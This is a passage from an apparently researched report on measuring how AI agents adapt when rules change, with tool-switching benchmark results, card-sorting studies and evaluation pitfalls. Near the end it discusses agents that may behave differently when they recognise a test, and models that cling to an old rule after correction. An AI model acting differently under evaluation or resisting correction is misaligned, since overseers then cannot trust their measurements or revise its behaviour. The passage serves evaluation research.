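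Every case in the task changes, so reversing every answer is always right. If a chatbot reversed all its answers after one objection about a return on day 20, it would accept returns on day 40 and refuse them on day 5. A version of the game in which only two of the four words change would be more like a revision.

### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes the most realistic of these tests. Agents had three groups of tools for scheduling meetings. The groups did the same job, but only one worked at a time, and the agents got no notice when the working group changed.

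Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved each session and continued it in three ways: B kept working, A worked again, or C worked for the first time. All three continuations started from the same history, so any differences came from the change or from chance. Each model had 16 runs. The table gives the share of calls that went to the working group, followed by the share of turns on which the agent completed its task.

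| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% / 98% | 52% / 100% | 25% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% / 94% | 53% / 75% | 40% / 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% / 100% | 82% / 99% | 17% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% / 80% | 74% / 74% | 23% / 39% |

All four models completed the fewest tasks when C started to work. Other figures are easy to misread without the first column. GPT-5.5 routinely called several groups at once, so it sent only 52% of its calls to A when A returned. Its share was the same when nothing changed, so the low figure doesn't indicate slow adaptation. MiMo sent 82% of its calls to A when A returned, probably because it had never stopped relying on A, since it sent only 40% of its calls to B while B kept working. Ye similarly counts perseveration only if the agent had settled on the previous group before the change.

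Ye's overall accuracy score multiplies the shares from successive periods. An agent that always calls the working group and one other completes every task but scores $0.5^3 = 0.125$ over three periods. Ye therefore recommends reporting completed tasks separately from the number of groups an agent uses. Extra calls take time, but they protect the agent when a tool fails.

An added instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. GPT-5.5 had already completed most tasks, so much of its gain probably came from making fewer unnecessary calls. The poor scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek therefore reflected their default behaviour more than a fixed limit on what they could do.

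### Whether a small game predicts adaptation to a revised norm

Games are useful for testing adaptation because the developer knows exactly when the rule changed and what the right answer is, and she can easily repeat the game thousands of times. If a model can't give up an arbitrary rule after clear feedback, she has good reason to worry about how it will respond to subtler feedback about a real norm.

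Success in a game is weaker evidence that a model will adapt well when retrained. During a game, the model's weights stay fixed, and it adapts by reading its earlier moves and the feedback on them. Retraining changes the weights, so a model could do well in a game and badly in retraining. A sorting rule is only a few turns old when it changes, whereas a model may have learned a norm from thousands of training examples. Most games also have no cases that the rule change leaves unaffected, so they don't test whether the agent still handles such cases correctly.

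There is little direct evidence on whether card-sorting scores predict how well a model adapts in other settings. Haznitrama and colleagues compared models' scores on the harder text version of card sorting with a benchmark of how well they perform when the task changes during a conversation. The correlation was 0.24 and not statistically significant. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.76, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The average score across all their psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with general benchmarks, so much of what such tests measure may be general ability.

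Even within a single game, Centaur adapted less well than the original model when it had to act, although its training had included reversal tasks. Li and colleagues also list as an open question how relevant their tasks are to real situations.

Other tests resemble rule revisions more closely, but each omits part of the problem. SafePyramid tests whether models understand unfamiliar rules, but the models have no old norm to give up. The Skill revision study used real edits but left the models' weights unchanged. A developer can use a game to screen out models that adapt badly, but she still needs to test her own revision on the model she plans to release.

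### How a test can mislead

Test cases can leak into the training data. If 30 of 100 cases have leaked and the chatbot has memorised them, a true accuracy of 70% appears as 79%. Leaks are especially likely when the same language model writes the training examples and the test cases, since it may produce near-copies. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by varying the parameters of each task, such as the reward probabilities. Centaur was trained on psychological experiments but scored no better on their benchmark than the model it came from. In the shop, the developer can vary the dates, products and wording, and keep some kinds of products out of training.

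Errors can also go unnoticed when the same model labels the training data and scores the test, as with TRACE, because the model will count its own mistakes as correct. Ye avoided this by using a short program to check each tool call against a list of working tools. Many norms are too complex for such a program, so people should score at least a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

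An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for explicit references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found them in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek and 37 of 44,240 from MiMo. This makes widespread recognition less likely but can't exclude it, because a cue may affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. The developer can mix test cases into ordinary requests and check whether compliance is similar on real requests of the same kind.

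Finally, the developer may stop measuring too soon. In some settings where Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' agents failed to learn the switch, the agents only needed more training, so anyone reporting that an agent failed to adapt should state how much training it received. An agent that seems to have adapted can also return to its old behaviour later, so the developer should keep her test cases and reuse them after every later round of training.
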